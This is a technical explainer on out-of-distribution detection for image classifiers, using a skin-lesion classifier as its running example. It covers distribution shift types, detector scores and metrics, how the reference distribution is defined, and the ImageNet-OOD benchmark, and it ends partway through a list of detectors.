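# Defining out-of-distribution relative to a reference distribution: how new sensors, new classes, corruption and synthetic images differ

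## Distributions, shifts and detectors: the basic terms

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a branch of machine learning that deals with inputs unlike those a model was built for. An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list for every image, so a bird classifier given a photograph of a sofa will return some species of bird. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such inputs so that the system can refuse them or pass them to a person. An input is OOD only relative to an expected, or reference, distribution, and two people working on the same system may expect different inputs.

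Suppose a hospital trained a classifier to sort photographs of skin lesions into malignant and benign, using images from one model of dermatoscope, the lit magnifier that dermatologists hold against the skin. The classifier then receives five new files: a mole photographed through another manufacturer's dermatoscope, a rash that belongs to neither class, an ordinary mole with a line of ink beside it, a file that decoded only halfway and is grey below the middle, and a generated image of a mole. Which of these are out-of-distribution?

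The training photographs may well have contained some ink. It is one of the seven categories in *DermArtifactDB*, a dataset of labelled artifacts in public collections of dermatoscope images, along with hair, ruler markings and gel bubbles. People could defend nearly any count from none to five, and choosing among these answers requires some basic terms.

### The joint distribution and how it shifts

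Write x for an image and y for its correct label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of image and label. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) is the distribution of images regardless of label, and p(y) is the distribution of labels, such as 10% malignant and 90% benign. p(y | x) is the probability of a label given the image, and p(x | y) is the distribution of images within a given class. If p(x, y) is the same in training and in use, there is no shift. Otherwise at least one factor has changed, and shifts are named according to which one.

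Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

Label shift changes p(y) but leaves p(x | y) unchanged. Suppose the skin classifier moves from a screening clinic, where 10% of lesions are malignant, to a cancer centre, where 40% are. Melanomas look the same in both places but are more common at the centre. If malignant and benign lesions are equally likely to produce a given image, the lesion in that image has a 10% chance of being malignant at the clinic and a 40% chance at the centre.

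In concept shift, the images stay the same but p(y | x) changes because someone has redefined the classes. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of sepsis, whose clinical definition changed from markers of inflammation to markers of organ dysfunction, so the same patient record could receive a different label.

Butler and colleagues also list a case in which p(y) stays the same and p(x | y) changes, such as when new imaging equipment renders the same disease differently. The second dermatoscope fits this description, although most of the OOD literature would class it as covariate shift. The distinction matters if, for example, the new device makes everything redder and redness had been evidence of malignancy, because the same pixels then indicate a different probability of malignancy and p(y | x) changes too.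 In a similar fictional example from Butler and colleagues, involving a sepsis model and two hospitals with different monitors, reweighting the data, a standard correction for covariate shift, did little, and the right remedy was to recalibrate the measurements. A new sensor therefore produces covariate shift in the strict sense only if the same pixels still support the same labels.

### Semantic shift has several definitions

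Most authors use "semantic shift" for the arrival of new classes, but their formal definitions differ. A widely used survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, defines it as a change in p(y), and *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still does. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define it as a change in p(y | x). Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, require that the training and test sets have no labels in common. Hodge and colleagues use the term to cover both label shift and concept shift. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) applies it to a single input whose true label is missing from the training labels.

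Three events at the skin clinic pull these definitions apart.

| Definition of semantic shift | Melanoma becomes commoner | Rashes turn up among the moles | Pathologists redefine "malignant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(y) changes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the share of malignant cases moves |
| p(y given x) changes | Yes, for ambiguous lesions | Yes in intent, though the formula struggles | Yes |
| No label in common | No | Only for the rashes taken alone | No |
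| True label not on the list | No | Yes, for each rash | No |

The formula is hard to apply to the rash because the training data contain nothing like it, so, strictly, p(y | x) has no training value to differ from. The same problem arises with the example Tamang and colleagues use to illustrate their definition, a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

The definition based on p(y) can be corrected with a qualification. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) specifies that p(y) changes to the extent that new classes appear. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) treats a new class as absent from the training data but present at test, which makes its appearance an extreme case of label shift.

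The choice affects whether a detector can work at all. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* that if only p(y | x) changes, no test on unlabelled images can determine which labelling rule is in force. The images have the same probability under the old rule and the new one, and so does anything computed from them. With even prior odds, the best possible test is therefore wrong half the time. This means that detecting semantic shift as Tamang and colleagues define it is sometimes impossible, whereas detecting new classes is only difficult.

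A detector gets its images one at a time, so the per-input reading suits it best. Under that reading, semantic shift means inputs whose true class is not one of the model's classes. Covariate shift means inputs that look different but still belong to one of those classes. Near-OOD inputs are hard to tell from in-distribution ones, while far-OOD inputs are easy to distinguish. For the skin classifier, a rash is probably near-OOD and a photograph of a bus is far-OOD.

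### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each input a score and uses a threshold to decide which inputs to flag. *CAMEO* (2026), a framework for diagnosing skin conditions, has a typical one. Its score measures how well an image's internal features match the pattern of features from HAM10000, a set of dermatoscope photographs, with 1 as a perfect fit. *CAMEO* sets the threshold at 0.9426, the fifth percentile of scores on a validation set of HAM10000 images, so at least 95% of those images pass. Because no OOD images were used to choose the threshold, it controls false alarms, but the number of misses is unknown.

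Even the false-alarm rate depends on the mix of classes, as *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out. Suppose a threshold flags 3% of benign lesions and 23% of malignant ones. It would flag 5% of all images at the screening clinic, where 10% are malignant, and 11% at the cancer centre, where 40% are malignant, even though every image is of a familiar kind.

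The simplest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a baseline. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, giving positive numbers that sum to 1. The MSP is the largest of these numbers.

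Suppose a three-class version of the skin classifier covers melanoma, mole and keratosis (a benign, wart-like growth), and the threshold is 0.60. For a clear photograph of a mole, the logits are 1 for melanoma, 4 for mole and 0 for keratosis. Their exponentials are 2.7, 54.6 and 1.0, which sum to 58.3, so the probabilities are 0.05, 0.94 and 0.02. The MSP is 0.94, so the image passes. A blurred photograph of a lesion with logits of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 gets probabilities of 0.47, 0.34 and 0.19. Its MSP of 0.47 is below the threshold, so the detector flags it.

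If a rash produces logits of 0.5, 3.5 and 0.2, its MSP is 0.92, so the detector accepts it as a mole. The probabilities must sum to 1 over the listed classes, which do not include "none of these". Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They did not dismiss the score, because real digits tended to score even higher and a detector needs only the difference.

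The Mahalanobis score looks at a network's internal features instead of its final probabilities. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced it for this purpose. One runs the training images through the network and records, for each, the list of numbers f(x) that the network computes just before its last layer. Averaging these lists class by class gives a centre μ_c for each class c. The spread of the training features around their own class centres gives a single covariance matrix Σ, which all classes share. For a new image one computes the squared distance to every centre,

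d_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

and keeps the smallest. If even the nearest class is far away, the image is suspect.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales distance by the normal variation in each direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, an image two units from the centre along the first has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1. An image two units away along the second has a squared distance of (2/0.5)² = 16, because the training images rarely vary that much in that direction. The full method of Lee and colleagues also slightly changes each input and combines scores from several layers.

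Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both scores measure something other than whether an input comes from a different distribution. MSP measures uncertainty about which listed label to assign, and the Mahalanobis score measures how unusual the features are. A network learns the features it needs for its own classes and need not learn others. When they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats.

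### AUROC and FPR@95

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores as more anomalous than a random in-distribution one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose four in-distribution images have anomaly scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and three OOD images have scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The OOD images score higher than two, three and four of the in-distribution images respectively. That is nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. In the dog experiment of Li and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 54%.

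The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system uses only one. A second common measure, FPR@95, therefore gives the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, and lower is better. In the usual convention, which *OpenOOD* (2022) follows, "positive" means in-distribution. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 in-distribution images and 40 OOD images, with the threshold set so that 95 of the in-distribution images pass. If 10 of the OOD images also pass, FPR@95 is 10/40, or 25%.

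Some papers swap the roles. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, sets the threshold to catch 95% of the anomalies and reports the share of normal inputs that are flagged. With the same 140 images, catching 38 of the 40 OOD images might mean flagging 30 of the 100 familiar ones, so the same detector would have an FPR@95 of 30% instead of 25%. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical benchmark, treats OOD images as positive for the AUROC but sets the FPR@95 threshold on the in-distribution images. The choice doesn't affect the AUROC, because reversing both the roles and the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

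The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested it against photographs of house numbers. MSP had an AUROC of 90%, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted about 68% of the house numbers. That share was 45% for the plain Mahalanobis score and under 4% for the full method. These 2018 results come from an easy pair of datasets and reveal little about performance on near-OOD images.

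### Detecting a shift or generalising across it

A classifier that correctly labels photographs from the second dermatoscope has generalised across the shift, while a detector that flags them has detected it. A system that does both discards correct predictions. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) therefore describes the ideal system as one that is robust to covariate shift and detects semantic shift. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues even count covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, because the classifier ought to handle them. Yang and colleagues report the same division across the field but allow exceptions. The makers of a high-risk medical system may want predictions only for inputs that closely match the training data, in which case the detector should reject inputs with either kind of shift.

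So "OOD detection" covers at least three tasks. New-class detection flags only inputs whose true class is not on the model's list of classes. Shift detection flags any input from a changed source, even if the model handles it correctly. Failure detection flags any input the model gets wrong, for any reason. Lin and colleagues describe recent research as moving towards failure detection.

Shift can be harder to detect in a model that generalises well. In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) examined 13 skin-lesion models trained to suppress information about which of two image collections a picture came from. The Mahalanobis score, computed over eight lesion classes, separated the second collection from the first with an AUROC of about 40%, worse than guessing. Images from the second collection lay closer to the class centres than the first collection's own test images did. The features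 still contained information about the source, since simple classifiers that Tran trained on them, with the sources as labels, told the collections apart with AUROCs of 72% to 81%. The models' training had specifically aimed to make the second collection indistinguishable from the first, so images from a source not used in training might be easier to detect.

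## Why the label needs a stated reference distribution

Whether the second collection of skin photographs in Tran's experiment was out-of-distribution depends on the definition, and every common definition leaves some choice to the user.

### When any difference counts

The broadest definition, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (2023) writes as P_train ≠ P_test, treats data as OOD whenever the test distribution differs from the training distribution. No two real sources match exactly, so this condition nearly always holds. If 10% of the skin clinic's lesions were malignant in the training year and 10.5% are malignant this year, this year's images are OOD. Photographs that the same nurse takes with the same dermatoscope after a change of bulb are also OOD.

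Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this definition, which they call difference-in-distribution. They worry that researchers can make progress on one limited kind of shift and believe that progress applies to OOD data in general. They distinguish four types of OOD data (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and offer a template for reporting which shifts a study covers.

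These names can be ambiguous. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses "complement-distributions" for test points from regions the training data doesn't cover, which may come from new classes or from an adversary. "Synthetic" has no settled meaning in this literature. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), an image dataset for OOD research, the synthetic OOD inputs include ordinary photographs with their colour channels shuffled. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) uses the word for data simulated from a distribution that a researcher designed in advance. The generated picture of a mole that reached the skin clinic is synthetic in a third sense.

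If the reference is the training images themselves, even an ordinary test set falls outside it. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) cites a result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that a new image is almost never a weighted average of the training images. Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution, and that anyone who builds an OOD test set has to make subjective choices.

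### Requiring almost no overlap

*OpenOOD v1.5* goes to the other extreme. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports finding no formal definition in earlier work and proposes one. Both the reference distribution and the new one are distributions over pairs (x, y) of input and label. The new distribution is OOD relative to the reference if, for every δ between 0 and 1, there is a region of pairs that

- contains more than δ of the new distribution's probability, and
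- contains less than ε of the reference distribution's probability, for every ε > 0.

If δ is 0.99, the region must hold more than 99% of the new data, and its share of the reference must be smaller than every positive number, which means zero. Such a region must also exist when δ is 0.999, 0.9999 and so on. Two distributions therefore qualify only if some boundary could completely separate them.

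Very few textbook examples meet this definition. Let the reference be N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the new data follow N(2,1). The region above 1 holds 84% of the new data but also 16% of the reference. Moving the boundary up to 3.09 cuts the reference's share to 0.1%, but the region then holds only 14% of the new data. Any region that holds some of the new data also holds some of the reference, because a normal density is positive everywhere. Neither N(2,1) nor N(100,1) is therefore OOD relative to N(0,1), although nobody would confuse N(100,1) with N(0,1) in practice.

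*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that error-free detection is impossible in general if the two distributions can produce the same inputs. This is an argument for requiring that they not overlap, since that requirement seems to pick out the problems that a perfect detector could solve.

This definition compares the overlap between image-label pairs, but a detector receives only the image. *OpenOOD v1.5* gives the example of a photograph of a car, relative to a dataset of animals. The pair (photograph, "car") has zero probability under the reference because "car" is not one of its labels. Any new class is therefore OOD, however closely its images resemble familiar ones. If the reference labels included moles but not rashes, an image of a rash that was identical to an image of a mole would still be OOD, and no detector could tell the two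 apart.

When the new data contain only familiar classes, the labels match, so only the images can distinguish the new data from the reference. Suppose the reference consists of sharp photographs of animals, and the new data are photographs of the same animals, so blurred that no fur or feathers are visible. The region "less fine detail than any reference photograph" contains all of the blurred images and none of the sharp ones, so the blurred images are OOD. Yet *OpenOOD v1.5* counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is one of the reference labels.

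The two positions are compatible if the reference distribution includes some equally blurred photographs. One in a million would be enough, since any region containing the blurred images would then have positive probability under the reference. But nobody can establish a share that small by inspecting a dataset, so someone has to state whether the system should expect blur.

### The same input against two alternatives

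In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) treat OOD detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that an input x came from the reference distribution p_in or that it came from some other distribution p_out. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for this choice is the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x). Among all rules with the same rate of false alarms, a threshold on this ratio misses the fewest OOD inputs, so the ratio also has the highest possible AUROC. Zhang and Wischik accept flagging x when its density p_in(x) is low as a way to find outliers, but not as a way to find OOD data.

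With N(0,1) as the reference, the logarithm of the ratio is easy to work out. Against N(2,1) it is

−(x − 2)²/2 + x²/2 = 2x − 2,

and against N(−2,1) it is −2x − 2. Now take x = −3. The first formula gives −8 and the second gives +4. An input of −3 is about 3,000 times likelier under the reference than under N(2,1), so someone who is worried about N(2,1) should accept it. It is about 55 times likelier under N(−2,1) than under the reference, so someone who is worried about N(−2,1) should flag it. The reference and the input are the same in both cases.

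Scoring by low density ignores this difference and gives −3 and +3 the same anomaly score. When the OOD data come from N(2,1), it gives an AUROC of about 86%, compared with about 92% for the ratio. Density does worse because reference inputs in the lower tail get high anomaly scores, even though N(2,1) hardly ever produces such values.

Scoring by low density has the advantage of detecting shifts in either direction. If the shift is to N(−2,1), the formula 2x − 2 has an AUROC of 8%, while density still has 86%. If shifts of 2 in either direction are equally likely, the best score is e⁻² cosh(2x), which increases with distance from zero. Low density ranks inputs in the same order, so it is optimal for that particular mixture of shifts.

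Low density is a very poor score for new data that sit inside the reference distribution. Zhang and Wischik give the example of new data drawn from N(0, ε²) for a small ε. With ε = 0.1, the new values cluster around zero, where the reference density is highest, and the AUROC of low density is about 6%. The same happens with images. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues found that a model fitted to the CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher density to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) still get this result from a recent type of generative model, with an AUROC of 10.5%. When they trained the model on house numbers and tested it on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 98%.

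Even the most probable outcome can be grounds for suspicion. A comment under the LessWrong post *the highest probability outcome can be out of distribution* gives an example. Suppose everyone knows that a die lands on six 20% of the time and on each other face 16% of the time. Twenty sixes in a row is the most likely sequence of twenty rolls. But a cheat who can always roll a six would produce it with probability 1, about 95 trillion times its probability without cheating. If sixes win money, the other players will rightly suspect cheating.

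Scores that don't state an alternative distribution usually imply one. Scoring by low density is equivalent to using a ratio against an alternative with constant density, as Zhang and Wischik point out, crediting Bishop (1994). Serrà and colleagues proposed adding an image's compressed size to its log density, which amounts to a ratio against a distribution that gives higher probability to images that compress well. Zhang and Wischik also write the entropy of a classifier's probabilities, a close relative of MSP, as such a ratio, though they know of no work on what its implied alternative looks like.

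Li and colleagues found much the same dependence in the features of real networks. They used the OOD images to compute a small number of directions in feature space, and restricting the Mahalanobis score to those directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes outside ImageNet, made the score worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs. Without seeing the OOD images, there is no way to tell which directions to keep.

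### Density depends on the units

Using a constant alternative also requires choosing a scale, because a distribution that is constant on one scale is not constant on another. Under N(0,1), the density is 0.242 at x = 1 and 0.130 at x = −1.5, so −1.5 is the more anomalous value. If the same quantity is recorded as y = eˣ, every small interval around x becomes eˣ times as wide but holds the same probability, so the density there is divided by eˣ. The densities become 0.089 for the first value and 0.580 for the second, which makes the first more anomalous even though only the scale has changed.

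This matters in practice for images because a camera's sensor records brightness roughly in proportion to the light that reaches it, whereas most image files store brightness on a curved scale. Two laboratories could model the same photographs perfectly, one on each scale, and disagree about which photographs have the lowest density. They would still agree on the ratio of two distributions' densities, because the stretching factor appears in both and cancels.

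### Significance tests and their power

A significance test can be defined from the reference distribution alone. It flags values of a chosen statistic that fall in the most extreme 5% under the reference. For N(0,1), it flags any x more than 1.96 from zero. The false-alarm rate is 5% no matter what the OOD data look like.

The reply is correct about false alarms, but the test's power, the share of OOD inputs it catches, depends on the shift. The test catches 52% of inputs from N(2,1), 8% from N(0.5,1) and practically none from N(0, 0.1²). A one-sided test that flags x above 1.64 has the same false-alarm rate and catches 64% of inputs from N(2,1), but it almost never catches one from N(−2,1). Choosing between the two tests requires some idea of which shifts to expect.

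Bomatter and colleagues have built a test of this type for images. They use a continuous normalising flow, a network that converts random noise into images, and run it backwards to convert an image into noise. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the output is 3,072 numbers, which should resemble independent draws from N(0,1) if the image belongs to the reference distribution. One check measures how closely the values follow the normal curve, and another tests for repeating patterns among them. The image's score is the more extreme of the two results. As in *CAMEO*, a held-out set of reference images sets the threshold.

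With CIFAR-10 as the reference, the AUROC was 94.6% for house numbers but only 67.1% for celebrities' faces. Bomatter and colleagues also tested artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images, for which the AUROC was 97% for JPEG compression, 64% for fog and 60% for changes in contrast. Two older density-based methods, Typicality and DoSE, reached about 70% on contrast but were no better than guessing on fog. Of the new method's two checks, the first was better at detecting changes in brightness and the second at detecting motion blur. The choice of checks therefore still determined which shifts the test could detect, even though nobody had to specify an alternative.

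Some of the highest scores went to CIFAR-10's own photographs, particularly those with large areas of plain background, which the flow fails to convert into proper noise. This experiment counts the damaged photographs as OOD, but *OpenOOD v1.5* would count them as in-distribution because they show the same ten kinds of object as the originals.

### One image or a batch

Strictly speaking, only a distribution can differ from another distribution, while a single input can only be more probable under one than under the other. If the reference is N(0,1) and the new source is N(0.5,1), a value of 0.3 could have come from either, and the best possible score for single inputs has an AUROC of 64%. Averaging 100 inputs from the same source raises the AUROC above 99.9%, because the expected averages for the two sources are still 0.5 apart but each average has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

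A hospital that compares each month's images with the training set can detect changes that no detector could find in a single image. The comparison can show that the source has changed, but not which patients' images to refuse. It may also detect changes that don't matter. In a batch of 10,000 images, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations is five times the standard error of the average, so a test will almost certainly detect it, even if it has no effect on any diagnosis. But five rashes among 10,000 moles would barely move the average, so the test could easily miss the images that the hospital needs to find.

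Guérin and colleagues consider a definition for batches, under which a set of images is OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a level the user chooses. They regard this definition as unambiguous once the level is set. But whether a set is OOD then depends on the classifier, and the definition doesn't determine whether any single image is OOD.

### Source, label list or the model's own errors

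Shift detection classifies a single image by its data source, new-class detection by whether its class is on the list of labels, and failure detection by whether the model gets it wrong. Suppose a clinic photographs a rash with the dermatoscope that took the training images. The rash is in-distribution by source, while a mole photographed with the second manufacturer's dermatoscope is OOD. If the label list is the reference instead, the rash is OOD and the mole is in-distribution, because the list includes moles but not rashes.

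Many benchmarks define OOD crudely by source, taking one public dataset as the reference and a different one as OOD. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, objected that the OOD data of practical interest differ from the reference in meaning, for some specified context. Datasets also differ in ways unrelated to their subject matter. Bomatter and colleagues describe an experiment by Heng and colleagues that compared CIFAR-10 with higher-resolution photographs of faces. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images to match the faces gave an AUROC of 99.9%, but shrinking the faces instead gave 50.2%, because the detector had been relying on the blur that enlargement adds.

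A label list removes that problem but creates others. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) finds that the usual definition of semantic shift is ambiguous, so some benchmarks are trivial and others contain OOD images that are practically undetectable. It can also be unclear whether an altered image still fits its label. Guérin and colleagues show a photograph of a dog at several levels of brightness and ask whether the brightest version is still a picture of a dog.

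They prefer to classify inputs by whether the model answers them correctly. If f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the correct one, the model's scope is the set of inputs for which f(x) = Ω(x), and every other input is "out-of-model-scope". The label is therefore specific to one model, and retraining that model can move an image into or out of scope.

Their brightness experiment shows how far this line can be from the others. A classifier was right about 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Given 100 original images and 100 images at factor 2, a perfect shift detector would flag all of the brightened images and none of the originals, for an AUROC of 100%. It would also discard about 80 correct predictions, stop about 20 wrong ones and let through about 6 wrong ones on the originals. Errors on familiar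 images are common, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data often contain some.

For a system whose only purpose is to avoid wrong answers, Guérin and colleagues have a strong case, but their definition is awkward for a classifier with only two classes. If the half-decoded file from the skin clinic shows only grey, and the classifier happens to answer "benign" for a benign lesion, the file is within the model's scope under their definition. Most clinicians would still want the system to flag it. The model's scope is also unknown while the system is running, because checking an answer requires the correct label.

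Engineers in aviation and road transport often start from the operational design domain, the set of conditions a system is meant to handle. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate this domain from both the training distribution and the model's scope, using the example of a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They reserve "OOD" for inputs that lie within the design conditions but outside the training distribution. Suppose the design covers rain and the training images show only dry weather. A wet runway is then OOD relative to the training data, even though the system is meant to handle it. Rejecting such images might be a sensible precaution for now, but the lasting remedy is to train on rain. If the design had excluded rain, the system should not have been used in those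 conditions.

### One benchmark with two references

*OpenOOD v1.5* directly tests how much the choice of reference distribution matters. Its main benchmark uses a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the standard version, the in-distribution images are 45,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs. The "full-spectrum" version also counts as in-distribution the images in ImageNet-C, which have artificial corruptions such as noise and blur; ImageNet-R, which shows the same objects in other styles, such as paintings and cartoons; and ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs that other researchers collected for the same classes. The classifier, the OOD images and the scoring rule stay the same.

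| | Standard | Full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of MSP, near-OOD | 76.02% | 60.79% |
| AUROC of MSP, far-OOD | 85.23% | 72.32% |
| Classifier's accuracy on the in-distribution side | 76.18% | 54.35% |

Because AUROC is an average over pairs of images, it can be estimated separately for the roughly 50,000 added images. For the overall near-OOD AUROC to fall to 60.79%, the AUROC between the added images and the near-OOD images must be about 47%. This means that MSP gives a restyled, corrupted or newly collected picture of a familiar object a higher anomaly score than a picture of an unfamiliar object slightly more than half the time. The AUROC between the added images and the far-OOD images is about 61%.

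Changing the reference also changes how detectors rank. In the standard version, MSP beats SHE (73.78%) and GradNorm (72.96%) on near-OOD images. In the full-spectrum version, it falls behind both SHE (61.21%) and GradNorm (62.70%). MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups, lost the least, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%. These results date from 2024 and are weak evidence of what the best detectors can do now, but they show that the ranking of the same detectors can reverse when different images count as in-distribution.

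*OpenOOD v1.5* treats the drop as a fault in the detectors, because a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call an altered picture of a dog unknown. This is reasonable if the label list defines the reference. But the accuracy figures imply that the classifier labelled only about 35% of the added images correctly, so a detector that flagged them all would stop nearly two wrong answers for each correct answer it discarded.

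## New classes: the ImageNet-OOD test

A classifier is always wrong about an image from a class it doesn't list, so rejecting the image never discards a correct answer. If the skin clinic's classifier can only answer melanoma, mole or keratosis, it will misclassify any rash, however well it is trained on those three classes. Both new-class detection and failure detection should therefore flag the rash. Flagging a cartoon of a dog, by contrast, may prevent an error or discard a correct answer, depending on how well the classifier handles cartoons.

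Ahmed and Courville say, for example, that a website that identifies species from naturalists' photographs should pass a possible new species to an expert, and that a diagnostic tool should not force a new disease into a known category. They also show why the context has to be specified. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that names objects should still recognise the bed. If the kitchen lowered that system's confidence in the bed, they would count that as bias.

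### Which classes count as new

An image from a class that is not on a dataset's label list can still show something that is, because classes overlap. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K come from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, whose classes are entries in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. Researchers often build OOD test sets from the ImageNet-21K classes that are not in ImageNet-1K. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives examples of overlap between the two groups. "Frozen dessert" is not an ImageNet-1K class, but "ice cream" is, and a picture of a frozen dessert may well show ice cream. If a detector correctly accepts that picture, the test counts a miss. An earlier test set, ImageNet-O, treats "pastry dough" as new although "dough" is an ImageNet-1K class. WordNet also lacks some of the links that would reveal these overlaps.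 For instance, it does not connect "herbivore" to "cattle", although pictures of herbivores include cattle.

Some classes have clearly distinct names but similar pictures. A viola is slightly larger than a violin, and people can hardly tell them apart in a photograph unless they appear side by side. Nearly every picture in the class "aqualung" shows a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is an ImageNet-1K class.

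A classifier's labels can also be ambiguous. Suppose its only classes are "dog" and "vehicle", and someone shows it a cat. A rule that separates dogs from vehicles may also separate animals from vehicles, and if "dog" is read as "animal", it is the right label for the cat. The training images fit both readings, so whether the cat is new depends on what the people who chose the classes intended the label for.

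Li and colleagues show that the same choice affects density scores. Suppose the reference data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with as many dogs as cats overall. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that learns the frequency of every breed will treat a typical dog as 100 times more anomalous than a typical cat. A model that only distinguishes dogs from cats will treat them alike. The coarser model is better for finding other animals.

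In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Long, Zhang and colleagues measure how new an image is instead of asking whether it is new. They compare the problem to the paradox of the heap, in which nobody can say how many grains one must remove before a heap of sand stops being a heap. They split the features of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, into a part that follows an image's subject and a part that follows its style, then measured how far each part lay from the nearest ImageNet-1K images. They used these distances to sort 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of semantic shift (subject) and eight of covariate shift (style). The lowest semantic levels contain things like animal subspecies, and the highest contain things like gaskets.

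With a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the AUROC of MSP rose by about 5.6 points per semantic level, or roughly 39 points from the lowest level to the highest. A detector's score on "new classes" therefore depends heavily on which new classes the test contains. But the levels reflect CLIP's particular measure of similarity between subjects, and a graded scale doesn't establish the level at which a clinic should start refusing images.

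### How the test set was built

Yang and colleagues dealt with ambiguous classes by leaving them out. Starting from ImageNet-21K, they removed

- every ImageNet-1K class, along with all broader and narrower classes, such as "frozen dessert";
- the classes under "organism", because WordNet files living things under both biological and everyday categories;
- classes that fall inside a widened version of an ImageNet-1K class. In the example above, "dog" widens to "animal", the most general category that still excludes vehicles, so "cat" has to go.

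After the removals based on names and on "organism", 5,074 candidate classes remained. Comparing the pictures in each with those in all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes would have taken more than five million comparisons. The researchers compared only classes with the same parent in WordNet, such as "microwave" and "coffee maker", which reduced the work to 13,831 pairs. Selecting the classes by eye took 20 hours, and a further six-hour review removed images that might have been mislabelled.

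ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes, including abattoirs, backscratchers and falafel. Because these images went through the same collection process as ImageNet-1K, they should differ from it mainly in subject. OpenImage-O, an older test set of new classes, comes from a different collection, so its images may also differ in style or composition.

ImageNet-OOD leaves out hard cases such as violas, so it provides no evidence about how a detector handles them, and a deployed system will still encounter them. It also contains no animal species, so it can't show whether a detector would flag a new one. Ahmed and Courville had already proposed a test that can show this. They train a classifier on all but one class of a dataset, use the held-out class as the new one, and repeat for every class. One version uses six kinds of spider. The held-out images come from the same source as the training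 images, but each held-out class requires training another network.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still uses ImageNet-OOD, combining it with two other sets to isolate semantic shift, though one of those is ImageNet-O, which contains the pastry dough example.

### Results on 13 networks

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Besides MSP and the Mahalanobis score, the detectors include

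- Max-Logit, which uses the largest logit without applying the softmax;
- Energy, which uses the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials;
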